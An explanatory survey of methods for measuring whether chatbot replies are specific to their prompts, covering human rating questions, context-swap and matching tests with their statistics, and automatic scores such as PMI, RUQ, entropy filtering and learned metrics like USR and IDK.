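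The researchers also asked about specificity even when a reply didn't make sense, and this affected the scores. Davinci, an OpenAI model without instruction training, scored 89% for sensibleness and 92% for specificity, so at least 3% of its replies counted as specific without making sense. TextDavinci, which had instruction training, scored 94% and 83%. Averaging the two scores would put Davinci ahead (90.5% against 88.5%), partly because of replies that Meena's procedure would have counted as failures on both questions. Users were equally inclined to keep talking to either model. The researchers suspect that Davinci's specificity made up for its other faults, but this is a guess because the study included only four models.

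A low-information reply can pass both of these specificity questions. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to throw a ball and is told to pick it up and then throw it. The answer makes sense and is specific to the question, but it is useless. Under their guidance, a reply can count as specific just by repeating the topic. After "I love Eurovision", "Me too" scores 0, but "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" scores 1. The remark about bread texture would probably pass too.

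Raters sometimes mark down a reply of this sort. In one example from Adiwardana and colleagues, one person says that Fiji is their favourite island and another asks what is nice about it. Workers labelled "Just a beautiful place" and "You can see some great scenery" as sensible but not specific. Both replies are on topic, but they would suit almost any island. Whether raters count a low-information reply as specific may therefore depend on whether they imagine it under an unrelated message or a different message on the same topic.

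To deal with answers like the one about the ball, the LaMDA team added a third yes-or-no question, about interestingness. Workers were to say yes if a reply was likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful. This should exclude the empty answer about the ball, but it doesn't measure how much a reply tells the user, so a witty remark can pass without giving any information, and plain advice to let the dough rise longer might fail.

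The same paper has a measure that comes closer. Workers checked whether claims about the outside world had support in a known source. *Groundedness* is the share of supported replies among those that make such claims, and *informativeness* is the share of supported replies among all replies. If a chatbot makes claims in 10 of 100 replies and 9 have support, its groundedness is 90% but its informativeness is 9%. If another makes claims in 80 of 100 replies and 60 have support, its groundedness is 75% and its informativeness is 60%. A reply like "That's a great idea" makes no such claim, so it lowers informativeness without affecting groundedness, which makes informativeness better suited to factual questions than to small talk.

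Some rating forms combine several faults in one option. In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) asked raters to score specificity on a five-point scale. The lowest option described a reply that ignores the user or is redundant, generic or vague, so a low score doesn't reveal which fault the rater saw. The highest described a reply that "addresses the user and is appropriate to the context", which arguably fits even a generic reply such as "Great question!". Pairs of raters gave scores within one point of each other 71% of the time, compared with the 52% expected if both had chosen at random.

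### Questions in recent evaluations

Researchers still use the wording from the early 2020s. In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) applied the "many different situations" question to differently trained versions of the language model Llama 2. Two versions both scored 90% for sensibleness, but one scored 82% for specificity and the other 68%. Specificity varied by four or five points between repeated runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but an evaluator who asked only about sense would have seen no difference between the two versions. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) repeats the question word for word, including the tennis example.

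Other recent rating forms use "specificity" differently. *Socio-Emotional Response Generation* (2024) begins with separate steps for consistency and specificity, but the lowest option on a later item describes a reply as neither specific nor consistent with its context. *SCORE* (2026) scores specificity separately from relevance and describes it in terms of how detailed and precise an answer is, which is closer to a test for low-information replies than to Meena's question. Its human study covered 50 question–answer pairs with two annotators each, so there was no majority when they disagreed. Specificity scores from different evaluations can't be compared without reading the question behind each score, whether a person or an LLM judge answered it.

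### Writing the questions and choosing the number of raters

An evaluator who wants to detect both kinds of vague reply needs at least three questions:

1. Does the reply make sense in this conversation?
2. Could the same reply have answered many other messages, including other messages on this topic?
3. Does the reply tell the user anything definite that they had not already said?

Mentioning other messages on the same topic should help raters recognise the remark about bread texture, and the instructions should include a similar example next to "That's nice". The third question is for requests for information or advice, and a low score on it means little in small talk. Factual accuracy should also have its own question, so that a helpful answer with one wrong temperature doesn't get the same mark as gibberish. Raters reading someone else's conversation should be asked about "what the user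 said", since "what you had said" only suits the person who was chatting.

Raters should judge sense first, as in Meena's procedure, but asking every question about every reply is safer. If answering "no" lets raters skip the remaining questions, they can save work by saying no. The evaluator can still apply Meena's rule afterwards by counting replies that don't make sense as not specific. To remove the same incentive to skip work, raters should have to choose yes or no each time, so that leaving a reply unmarked never counts as approval.

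Five raters per reply is a reasonable number for specificity. If all replies were equally hard to judge and raters made mistakes independently, 66% agreement would mean that each rater was right about 78% of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 88% of the time, and a majority of five about 93%. These mistakes also make chatbots look more alike, so a true difference of 20 points in specificity would show up as about 11 points with one rater per reply, 15 with three and 17 with five. Real replies vary in difficulty, and extra raters won't settle whether a reply like "Did you eat well?" is specific, so the split votes are worth publishing as well as the majority.

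A percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points with 100 replies and three points with 1,000. It also helps to mix in some replies from a program like GenericBot and some written by people for the same contexts, without telling raters the source of each reply. If the GenericBot replies score well above zero for specificity, the specificity question needs rewriting before anyone uses it to rank chatbots.

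## Swapping prompts to see whether a reply belongs to its own

When raters decide whether a reply would suit other messages, they have to imagine those messages. In a context swap, an evaluator instead puts the reply under a different message and checks whether raters still accept it. This requires only a set of prompts and each system's replies to them.

The evaluator pairs each reply with its own prompt and with another prompt from the same set. Raters see the pairs in random order, without knowing which are genuine, and say whether each reply is acceptable. No rater should see the same reply twice, because someone who has seen it under its own prompt will recognise the swap. A simple way to choose the other prompts is to shuffle the set until no prompt is in its original place, so that each appears once in each kind of pair. A system's score is its acceptance rate with its own prompts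 minus its acceptance rate with swapped ones.

Suppose raters accept 88% of bot A's replies when shown with their own prompts and 80% when shown with swapped ones, while the figures for bot B are 76% and 6%. Bot A leads by 12 points on acceptability with the original prompts, but bot B leads on the difference between its two rates, by 70 points to 8. Assuming each reply fits either every prompt, only its own, or none, 80% of A's replies are generic, 8% are specific and 12% are failures. For B, the shares are 6%, 70% and 24%.

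Both acceptance rates should appear next to the difference, since a bot with rates of 10% and 2% would also score 8. The choice of which prompts to swap also affects the score. GenericBot, with its two stock replies, should score about zero. But if questions are swapped with statements, its "ok" reply to a statement will appear under a question and raters will reject it, so GenericBot will earn points just for telling questions from statements.

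### How much of the difference could be chance

Suppose the percentages for A and B came from 100 replies each, with one judgement per pair, and that the judgements fell out like this:

| Raters accepted the reply under | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| Both prompts | 74 | 4 |
| Its own prompt only | 14 | 72 |
| The swapped prompt only | 6 | 2 |
| Neither prompt | 6 | 22 |

A permutation test starts from the assumption that a reply is no more acceptable under its own prompt than under another. If so, the labels "own" and "swapped" on a reply's two judgements are interchangeable. In each round, the evaluator tosses a coin for every reply, exchanges its two labels if the coin lands heads, and recalculates the difference between the "own" and "swapped" judgements. After, say, 10,000 rounds, the p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference was at least as large as the original one.

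Only replies that passed under one prompt and failed under the other affect the result. Bot A has 20 of these, split 14 to 6, and coin tosses produce a split at least that favourable about 6% of the time. So 100 replies are not quite enough to show that A's replies depend on their prompts at all. Coin tosses would almost never produce B's split of 72 to 2.

A bootstrap shows how large the difference might be. The evaluator draws 100 prompts with their judgements at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. Over many draws, the middle 95% of results would run from about −1 to 17 points for A and from 60 to 80 for B. With 1,000 prompts and the same percentages, A's range would narrow to about 5 to 11. If several raters judge a reply, or the evaluator tries it under several prompts, those judgements have to stay together in each draw because they are not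 independent.

### Why a direct rating is not enough

The most thorough use of swaps comes from research on animated characters. The GENEA Challenge is a contest for systems that generate a character's gestures from recorded speech. *A large, crowdsourced evaluation of gesture generation systems on common data* (2021) describes the first contest, in which people were asked to rate from 0 to 100 how appropriate the gestures were for the speech, disregarding the quality of the movement. Gestures recorded from a real person had a median rating of 81 with their own speech. With unrelated speech, they still had a median of 56, while the best competing system reached 50. Raters seem to have given the gestures credit for looking natural even when they had nothing to do with the words.

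For the next contest, the organisers compared each system only with itself. According to *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (2023), they took 48 short clips and shuffled the gestures so that none stayed with its own speech. Raters then watched two videos with the same speech, one with its own gestures and one with gestures from another clip, and chose the better match or called a tie. With each tie counted as half a correct answer, raters picked the right video 74% of the time for real gestures, compared with 50% expected from guessing. One system's gestures had looked as human as the real ones, with a median rating of 71 against 70, but raters matched them correctly only 57% of the time. Another system had a rating of just 36 but a matching score of 60.5%. The two systems' matching scores are too close to rank, even though their ratings for looking human were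 far apart.

*The GENEA Challenge 2023* (2023) added a test closer to the chatbot case. Each system generated movements for a listening character twice, once from the actual partner's speech and movements and once from a different partner's. Raters compared the two versions on a scale from −2 to 2, where zero meant no preference for the one generated from the actual partner. The best system averaged 0.09, and only three of the fourteen did significantly better than chance, so most of the characters' movements would have suited another partner about as well.

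Fluent writing could have a similar effect on people who judge chatbots, and it does affect LLM judges. *APM* (2026) reports an experiment in which an LLM judge scored how personalised a chatbot's replies were, although neither the chatbot nor the judge had any information about the user. Telling the chatbot to act as if it knew the user well raised its score by 369%. A swap would have exposed the pretence, because replies that only sound personal suit one user as well as another.

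### Picking the right prompt from several

In a matching test, the judge sees one reply and several candidate prompts, and has to say which prompt the reply answers. With *k* candidates, a judge who guesses is right 1/*k* of the time. If the judge recognises some replies and guesses the rest, then

share recognised = (accuracy − 1/*k*) ÷ (1 − 1/*k*).

With four candidates, an accuracy of 70% means the judge recognised about 60% of the replies and guessed the rest. A judge that only guessed would get 33 or more out of 100 right less than 5% of the time.

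Matching works well for descriptions that people accept too easily. If Forer had asked his students to pick out their own sketch from three equally general ones, they could only have guessed. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* describes such a test for astrologers, designed with the approval of a leading astrologers' organisation. Practising astrologers had to match a birth chart with one of three profiles from a standard personality questionnaire. They predicted they would be right at least half the time. They were right about a third of the time, which is what guessing would produce. Agreeing on the prediction in advance made the result harder to explain away.

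An evaluator who uses a matching test still needs to judge quality separately, because a wrong reply can be easy to match to its prompt. For example, "Bake it in the freezer" is bad advice, but it clearly belongs with a question about bread.

The test also works in reverse, with one context and several replies. *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a description of a user, a question and two replies, and asked which reply suited the user better. The right answer was the reply that most of nine human judges had chosen. In the easy pairs, the wrong reply was general or did not fit the user. In the hard pairs, both replies were of similar quality, and even the judges agreed only moderately. On questions written with a particular user in mind, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 90.6% of the time for easy pairs and 69.1% for hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. Newer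 models have replaced GPT-4.1, but the gap shows how much a matching score depends on which wrong replies are offered. The study also dropped pairs on which people agreed very little, so even the hard set leaves out many of the replies that people could not tell apart.

### GPT-4's comments on shuffled papers

The best-known swap involving a language model tested whether its comments on scientific papers were specific to each paper. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 review 3,096 papers from *Nature* journals and 1,709 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. A program then extracted the separate points from GPT-4's reviews and the human reviews, and matched the points they shared. When people checked its work, the program had F1 scores, which penalize both missed items and false finds, of 96.8%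 for extracting points and 82.4% for matching them.

On average, an individual human reviewer of a *Nature* paper had also made 30.85% of GPT-4's points, about the same overlap as between two human reviewers (28.58%). The researchers then shuffled GPT-4's reviews among papers from the same journal and subject category. If the reviews had been generic, the overlap would have stayed the same, but it fell to 0.43%. For ICLR papers, it fell from 39.23% to 3.91%. About a tenth of the ICLR overlap remained after the shuffle, perhaps because papers in the same field tend to have the same weaknesses.

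These results rule out the idea that GPT-4 wrote much the same review for every paper and agreed with human reviewers only because some complaints fit any paper. They provide less evidence about the points that no human reviewer had made, which were 42% of GPT-4's points on the *Nature* papers. Those points matched nothing before the shuffle, so they could be entirely generic without affecting the result. The program also compared what the points said without checking whether they would be acceptable comments on another paper. It might well treat "test this protein model on more datasets" and "test this climate model on more datasets" as different points, even though they are nearly the same advice.

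Liang and colleagues also asked 308 researchers about GPT-4's comments on their own papers. Only 31% found the comments at least as specific as peer reviewers', while 33% found them less specific than many reviewers' but more specific than some. GPT-4's comments could thus be about the right paper and still be less specific than an expert's. The overlap can fall almost to zero in a swap even for comments like these.

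### Swapping the user

To test a chatbot that tailors its answers to people, an evaluator can keep the prompt the same and change the user. Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, did this with 1,000 questions from users of a Chinese AI assistant. Each question came with a short profile of the user, with details such as age, education and how often they liked or disliked replies. Seven assistants answered every question once with the profile and once without, and a reward model chose between the two replies.

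The reward model preferred the untailored reply 62.5% of the time without the user's profile and 54.8% of the time with it. Tailored replies therefore gained 7.7 points when the profile was included, though they still lost slightly more often than they won. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of that gain. The remaining 43%, about 3.3 points, did not depend on having the right profile. Without the swap, the whole gain would have seemed to come from replies that suited the user.

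The judge in that study was a model. In a separate test, it chose the same reply as real users 82% of the time when it had their profiles, about as often as human annotators did (83%).

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) applied the same check to language models that predict how a particular person will judge replies. The models received examples of past judgements, either by that person or by other people. The person's own examples gave better predictions for 15 of 21 people for judgements of harmlessness, and for 20 of 21 for judgements of helpfulness. The helpfulness result is much firmer, because if the source of the examples made no difference, a count of at least 20 would occur only about once in 95,000 times, while a count of at least 15 would occur about 4% of the time.

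*Less Is Personal* (2026) makes the swap before the model writes anything. The researchers gave a model records of a user's past behaviour to help with tasks such as writing headlines and tagging films, then replaced them with other people's records. On a scale where the user's own records scored 100, random strangers' records scored 98.5, and strangers' records matched for topic, length and relevance to the task scored 99.1. The researchers also measured how much the records raised the log probability of the intended output. The user's own records raised it by 0.041 per token (a word or part of a word), matched strangers' by 0.024 and random strangers' by 0.012. By this measure, matched strangers' records gave more than half the benefit of the user's own, so a comparison with random strangers alone would have overstated how much the benefit depended on whose records they were.

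### Choosing the other prompts

The same problem arises when an evaluator swaps prompts. Most randomly chosen prompts are about something else, so low-information replies seem specific to their own prompts. Automatic metrics trained to tell real replies from random ones have the same weakness. The table shows how the three replies to the baker might fare as the swapped prompts become more similar to the baker's.

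| Prompt above the reply | "Great question!…" | "Bread texture depends on…" | "The dough probably needs a longer rise…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why does my knee hurt on stairs?" | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| "Why does my sourdough crust go soft as it cools?" | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| "My sourdough is dense in the middle, and it already rises for a whole day in a hot kitchen." | Accept | Accept | Reject |
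| "Why is the centre of my sourdough so heavy?" | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The question about soft crust, unlike the one about knees, also shows that the remark about bread texture is not specific to its original prompt, because raters accept it there too. The third prompt changes one detail so that a longer rise becomes bad advice, which tests whether a reply depends on that detail.

Suppose bot C writes only remarks like the one about bread texture. Raters accept 85% of its replies under their own prompts, 5% under unrelated prompts and 70% under other prompts on the same topic. With unrelated prompts, C scores 80 points and beats bot B, which scored 70. With prompts on the same topic, C scores only 15, while B scores 50 if raters accept 26% of its replies. An evaluator should therefore use both kinds of prompt and report the two scores separately, because an average would hide that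 C's replies depend on little besides the topic.

Prompts should also match in format and language. If one prompt asks for a poem and the other for a list of ingredients, or if only one is in Spanish, a judge can spot the swap without considering what the reply says. A reply that begins "Hi Maria" will also look wrong under a message from Tom, even if the rest would suit anyone, so the evaluator can remove such greetings before the test.

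The advice about a longer rise is just as good for the last prompt in the table, because the baker is asking the same thing in other words. Counting that against the bot would penalise it for answering both questions correctly. Before the test, someone who knows the subject should check the swapped pairs and remove any where a good answer to one prompt would also answer the other.

Some overlap will remain, so it helps to test experts' replies with the same swaps. If raters accept 95% of the experts' replies under their own prompts and 20% under other prompts on the same topic, the experts score 75 points, which is a fairer target for a chatbot than 100. The recorded gestures in the GENEA contest served the same purpose and reached only 74%.

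Better prompts do not help with a reply that merely repeats the user's words. "So your sourdough is coming out dense in the middle!" fits its own prompt and hardly any other, much like ELIZA's line about the boyfriend. Some measures of specificity give higher scores for such repetition. *FeedEval* (2026), a system for judging feedback on student essays, bases its specificity score on how many feedback sentences refer to the essay and how much of the essay they cover. Feedback that quoted every sentence and called each one interesting could score very well on specificity, although FeedEval also judges other qualities.

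An evaluator can measure how well repetition alone scores by adding a simple program that turns each prompt into a statement and sends it back. If raters accept most of its replies under their own prompts, asking whether a reply is "acceptable" is too weak a test. Asking whether the reply tells the user something they had not already said should bring the program's score close to zero. In a matching test, the evaluator can also blank out the words that a reply shares with its prompt. The advice about rising time would still be recognisable from "rise" and "bake", while the repeated sentence would have almost nothing left. Blanking also makes some good replies harder to match, so the evaluator should run the test with and without it and look for systems whose accuracy drops much more than the experts' does.

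## Scoring automatically how much a reply depends on its prompt

Raters are too slow and expensive to check every version of a chatbot, so researchers have looked for scores that a computer can calculate. Many of these scores start from the probabilities that a language model gives to each next word. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply, written p(reply | context). These probabilities are tiny, so researchers use their logarithms. In base 2, a value of −8 means a probability of 1 in 256, and each decrease of 1 halves the probability.

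Treating the most probable reply as the best one favours replies that are common whatever the prompt. Suppose 5% of people answer "What did you do today?" with "Not much", while the other 95% describe their day in their own words, and no single description has a probability above one in a million. "Not much" is then by far the most probable reply, even though 95% of people would say something more informative.

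### Why bland replies are so probable

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, analysed this problem in the small chatbots of the time, which learned from pairs of messages and replies. By "universal replies" they mean short, general ones such as "That's great!". In one of their examples, someone says they would add *Metropolis* to a list. The real replies include praise for the film, a remark about its background art and a question about whether it is based on a book. Two French translations of the same message hardly differ, because a translation has to keep the meaning of the original, while a reply only has to follow on from it.

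Wu and colleagues split the probability of a reply into two parts, one for choosing its words and one for putting them in order:

log p(reply | prompt) = log p(words | prompt) + log p(order | words, prompt).

When the training data contain many different replies to a prompt, a model does best by favouring words that many of those replies share. In the *Metropolis* example, "film" appears in several replies but "director" in only one. Wu and colleagues argue that the prompt hardly affects the word order of an informative reply, so the model mostly learns which orders are grammatical. It therefore tends to produce common words in a familiar order, whatever the prompt.

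The derivation depends on strong simplifications, such as treating the words of a reply as independent and assuming that every informative reply answers the same number of prompts. It makes the tendency plausible but can't show how strong it is. The "Not much" example also suggests that better training would not fully solve the problem, because a model that had learned human conversation perfectly would still give the bland reply the highest probability.

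Developers now also train chatbots on people's preferences, so this argument no longer explains most of the chatbots' vagueness. It still applies to anyone who grades replies by their probability.

### Subtracting the general probability

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, proposed choosing replies by their mutual information with the prompt instead. For a single prompt and reply, this is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more probable the reply is given its context than it is in general:

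PMI = log₂ p(reply | context) − log₂ p(reply).

Suppose a generic reply has a base-2 log probability of −8 given the context and −9 overall, while a specific reply has −20 and −45. The generic reply is about 4,000 times as probable as the specific one in this context. But PMI ranks the specific reply first, because the context makes it about 33 million times as probable (a gain of 25 bits) and only doubles the probability of the generic reply (a gain of 1 bit).

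The table extends this example to other replies to the baker with the dense loaf. All values are invented. The last two columns replace the reply's overall probability with its probability given other questions about sourdough.

| Reply | Given this prompt | Overall | PMI | Given other sourdough questions | Gain over those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great question!…" | −8 | −9 | 1 | −8 | 0 |
| "Bread texture depends on…" | −18 | −40 | 22 | −19 | 1 |
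| "The dough probably needs a longer rise…" | −20 | −45 | 25 | −28 | 8 |
| The baker's own message, repeated back | −5 | −50 | 45 | −25 | 20 |
| A jumble of bread words | −70 | −110 | 40 | −74 | 4 |

The remark about bread texture gets almost as high a PMI as the real advice, because a reply about bread is improbable in conversation generally. But its log-probability is only 1 bit higher after its own prompt than after other sourdough questions, compared with 8 bits for the advice. As with swapped prompts, detecting a low-information reply requires a comparison with prompts on the same topic.

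The last two rows show replies that PMI overrates. A jumble of words is improbable in any context, so even a small increase in its probability after this prompt counts as a large gain. A reply that repeats the prompt is easy to predict once the model has read the prompt and very hard to predict otherwise. PMI also doesn't measure truth, so "Bake it in the freezer" could score well.

Li and colleagues used an adjustable version that subtracts only part of the general probability:

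score = log p(reply | context) − λ log p(reply).

Setting λ to 0 ranks replies by probability alone, and setting it to 1 gives PMI. In the table, the advice overtakes "Great question!" once λ is above ⅓. At λ = ½, the jumble drops to last place with −15, but the repeated prompt still comes first with 20. The researchers found that subtracting the general probability could make a chatbot's sentences ungrammatical, because fluent wording is also common. So they subtracted it only for the first few words of a reply.

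### How to estimate the general probability

A model can calculate the first term of PMI directly, but the second is harder because nobody says anything without a context. One solution is to average the reply's probability over many prompts:

p(reply) ≈ [p(reply | prompt 1) + … + p(reply | prompt *N*)] ÷ *N*.

This makes PMI an automatic form of the context swap, with a language model in place of the raters. If the average includes the reply's own prompt, PMI cannot exceed log₂ *N*, or about 10 bits for 1,000 prompts. This range is enough to identify generic replies, whose scores are near zero, but not to distinguish a very specific reply from an extremely specific one.

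PMI is also a sum over words, so long replies can build up high scores. Dividing by the number of words makes replies of different lengths easier to compare, but it lowers the score of a specific reply with a long, polite opening. Each word contributes the log of its probability with the context minus the log of its probability without the context. Looking at each word's contribution can show that a reply has one useful sentence surrounded by generic ones.

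### Predicting the prompt from the reply

PMI also equals log p(context | reply) − log p(context), so a specific reply is one from which a model could guess the prompt. The remark about Roger Federer strongly suggests that the previous message was about tennis, while "That's nice" gives almost no clue. When several replies answer the same prompt, p(context) is the same for all of them, so ranking them by PMI gives the same order as ranking them by p(context | reply).

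For the adjustable score, this gives a second version that Li and colleagues also used:

score = (1 − λ) log p(reply | context) + λ log p(context | reply).

In practice, a separate model made the reverse prediction, so the two versions could give different results. The reverse model also needs a complete reply, so the chatbot first produced a list of probable candidates and then reordered it, which cannot help if every candidate is bland.

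Khayrallah and Sedoc argue that the reverse form measures relevance, and the table supports this. The prompt is easy to guess from the remark about bread texture, and even easier to guess from a reply that repeats the prompt. Khayrallah and Sedoc also say that Li and colleagues reported improvements from using mutual information, but that later experiments did not always find any.

### Testing whether a chatbot prefers "I don't know"

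Khayrallah and Sedoc's own diagnostic, Relative Utterance Quantity (RUQ), uses the chatbot's probabilities rather than the replies it sends. For each prompt in the training data, it compares the chatbot's length-adjusted scores for "I don't know" and for the reply in the data. RUQ is the percentage of prompts for which the reply in the data scores higher. A chatbot should do well on this test easily, since it was trained on those replies.

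The researchers' first chatbot, trained on DailyDialog, a set of practice conversations for people learning English, preferred the reply it had been given over "I don't know" for only 28.5% of prompts. They then tried many training settings, such as the size of the vocabulary and the strength of the techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. They kept the version whose replies shared the most wording with replies written by people, and it raised this percentage, the RUQ, to 95.3%. The first chatbot's preference for "I don't know" was therefore not an unavoidable result of the data.

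Human ratings changed much less. On a five-point scale, average interest rose from 2.6 to 2.7 and average coherence from 3.5 to 3.8. A chatbot can stop preferring "I don't know" and still say little of interest. RUQ also tests only the phrases an evaluator thinks to include, so a chatbot with a high score might still prefer "That's great!". Computing it requires the chatbot's probabilities and ideally its training data, which outsiders seldom have for commercial systems.

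### Counting rare words and repeated replies

Some scores need only counts. The measure of word rarity that See and colleagues used to vary their chatbot's specificity is called normalised inverse document frequency (NIDF). If a collection has *R* replies and *c* of them contain a word, the word's inverse document frequency is

IDF = log(*R* / *c*).

NIDF rescales this so that the most common word scores 0 and the rarest scores 1:

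NIDF = (IDF − lowest IDF) / (highest IDF − lowest IDF).

Suppose that in a collection of 100,000 replies, the most common word appears in 50,000 and the rarest in one. With base-10 logs, their IDFs are 0.3 and 5. A word that appears in 100 replies has an IDF of 3 and an NIDF of about 0.57. A reply's score is the average NIDF of its words.

Examples from See and colleagues show how misleading a rarity score can be. In reply to a user who is studying law, "So you are a law student?" scores 18.3%, while "That sounds like a lot of fun" scores 18.4%. "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test" scores 38.5%, and a string of fragments from several languages scores 71.9%. Even when a reply is well formed, the score doesn't take the prompt into account, so an advanced chemistry term would raise it as much in a reply about bread as in one about chemistry.

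Another approach is to count how many different prompts a reply appears under. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, used this to remove generic replies before training. The entropy of a reply is

H(reply) = −Σ p(prompt | reply) log₂ p(prompt | reply),

where the sum runs over all the prompts that the reply follows in the data. A reply that always follows the same prompt has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that follows eight different prompts equally often has 3. "I don't know" has a high entropy. The same calculation works for prompts, where "What did you do today?" scores high because people answer it in many ways, and "What color is the sky?" scores low.

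In DailyDialog, about 87% of messages had an entropy of zero. Removing pairs in which the reply scored above 1 bit cut the training data by 7%, and also removing pairs in which the prompt did brought the total cut to 12%. The cut-off doesn't carry over to other data, so the researchers used 4 bits for film dialogue and 0.5 for Twitter.

Most messages score zero because they appear only once, and a reply that appears once has zero entropy however generic it is. For example, "That's nice, Maria" and "That's nice, Tom" count as two different replies. Csaky and colleagues therefore also grouped sentences with similar meanings, which put many versions of "How are you?" together. But it also produced one cluster of more than 5,000 sentences that had little in common, and they had to leave it out.

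They compared the resulting chatbots on 17 automatic metrics and left human evaluation for later. When Khayrallah and Sedoc trained a chatbot on data filtered in this way, its RUQ rose only from 28.5% to 37.9%. It still preferred "I don't know" for most prompts, so the filter can be at most part of the solution.

Entropy may now be more useful for studying a chatbot's output. Current chatbots rarely repeat a long reply exactly, but they may reuse an opening or a closing offer of help. An evaluator could split replies into sentences, group those with the same meaning and list the groups that appear in replies to the most prompts.

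### Training a model to recognise real replies

Many older metrics compared a chatbot's reply with one written by a person and counted the words they shared. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, show that on one of these metrics, a fixed string of the ten most common words and punctuation marks in a dataset scored 25.6, 3.6 points higher than a trained chatbot.

USR scores a reply without comparing it to one written by a person. One part of USR is a language model trained to distinguish the real next reply in a conversation from one taken at random from elsewhere. The model's score for a new reply is its estimated probability that the reply is real. Generic replies appear as both real and random examples in training, so Mehri and Eskenazi expect them to score about 0.5.

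This score is closely related to PMI. If half the training examples are real and half are random, a perfect classifier would give each reply a score of

1 / (1 + 2^−PMI).

A generic reply that gains nothing from its context scores 0.5, as Mehri and Eskenazi expect, and one that gains 1 bit scores 0.67. The advice to the baker gains 25 bits and scores almost 1. The remark about bread texture gains 22 bits and also scores almost 1, because a random reply is seldom about bread. The classifier can learn to reject replies like that remark only if its training includes harder examples.

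In *MME-CRS*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used somewhat harder examples for their own metric. They picked ten random replies, ranked them by similarity to the real one and used one from the middle as the wrong answer. The most similar reply would have been a harder test, but it might also have been a good answer.

Mehri and Eskenazi compared USR with human ratings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank replies in the same order, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In conversations based on interesting facts, the part of USR trained to recognise real replies had a correlation of 0.49 with human ratings of how interesting the replies were, compared with 0.58 between human raters. In conversations between people playing characters, its correlation with those ratings was 0.26. The complete metric, which also measures fluency and use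 of facts, had a correlation with ratings of overall quality of 0.42 in the first dataset and 0.47 in the second.

USR also ranked whole systems in the same order as people did in both datasets. But one dataset had only five sources of replies and the other had four, and one source in each was a person, whose replies were much better than the rest. Mehri and Eskenazi say that developers can use USR to choose between versions of a model, but not to claim that their system is better than someone else's.

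### A metric trained on one wrong answer

Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2022), in *Relevance in Dialogue*, tried replacing the random replies with a single wrong answer, "i don't know." To build the resulting metric, IDK, they trained only a simple classifier on the output of BERT, a language model already trained to predict whether one sentence follows another. This required 3,750 conversations and no human ratings.

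On HUMOD, a set of film dialogues, IDK's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings of relevance. IDK did about as well on replies to English-practice conversations (0.53), but much worse on two other sets. The table gives the Spearman correlations for IDK and some of the earlier metrics that Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz tested.

| What the metric measures | Film dialogue (HUMOD) | English practice (P-DD) | Fact-based chat (USR-TC) | Chats with people and bots (FED) |
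|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reply given its context | 0.19 | 0.65 | −0.24 | 0.07 |
| Improbability of a complaint about relevance afterwards | −0.06 | −0.26 | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Real reply or random reply | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Links between the topics of the messages (GRADE) | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Real reply or "i don't know" (IDK) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The metric based on conditional probability did well on P-DD, the dataset released with it, but ranked fact-based replies partly in reverse. This is likely because a reply with an unusual fact is less probable than a bland one, even if people find it more relevant. The complaints in the second row are sentences such as "Why are you changing the topic?" The metric that uses them also did best on the dataset released with it. *C-PMI* (2023) later added PMI to a similar approach. It measures how strongly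 a conversation and a reply are connected when a test sentence follows them.

Half the replies in HUMOD are the original ones and half are random, so a metric can do well there just by recognising replies from other films. Every reply in the fact-based set is an attempt to answer its own conversation, which is closer to a real comparison between chatbots. IDK's correlation on that set was only 0.18.

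There is only weak evidence that IDK detects generic replies, despite its name. When Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz used random replies instead of "i don't know", the correlations changed only slightly, to 0.61 on HUMOD and 0.12 on the fact-based chats. The human raters also judged relevance, not specificity. And because every "i don't know" in training was a wrong answer, IDK learned to give that reply a very low score in all contexts. The researchers acknowledge that it is sometimes relevant, but their attempt to allow for this did not improve the results.

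### Correlations with human ratings

Researchers soon proposed many metrics of this kind. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compared 23 of them on ten datasets because researchers had tested most on different data. Many were built in much the same way, by training a model to tell real replies from wrong ones, often on DailyDialog or on the character-playing conversations that See and colleagues used.

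Even combinations of metrics had only modest success. In a 2022 competition to predict human ratings of chatbot replies, the winning entry, by Zhang and colleagues, reached an average correlation of 0.3104 across eleven sets of ratings. It combined scores for fluency, relevance, topic coherence, engagement and specificity. Removing the specificity score, which looks only at the reply, lowered the average to 0.3096, while removing both relevance and topic coherence lowered it to 0.1107.

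This suggests that a score that ignores the prompt adds little. But the raters in the competition were asked to judge appropriateness, content, grammar and relevance, not specificity, so detecting generic replies well would have done little to improve a score's agreement with their ratings.

In *CausalScore*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly a reply depends on each earlier message. In one example, the question "how much is the rent?" leads to "It's $200 a month", while other parts of the same reply answer other messages. To train their metric, they had people mark which earlier messages had prompted each of 2,444 replies. One classifier finds the messages that a reply seems to depend on, and another checks whether the dependence remains after accounting for a second message. The score averages the two classifiers' results.

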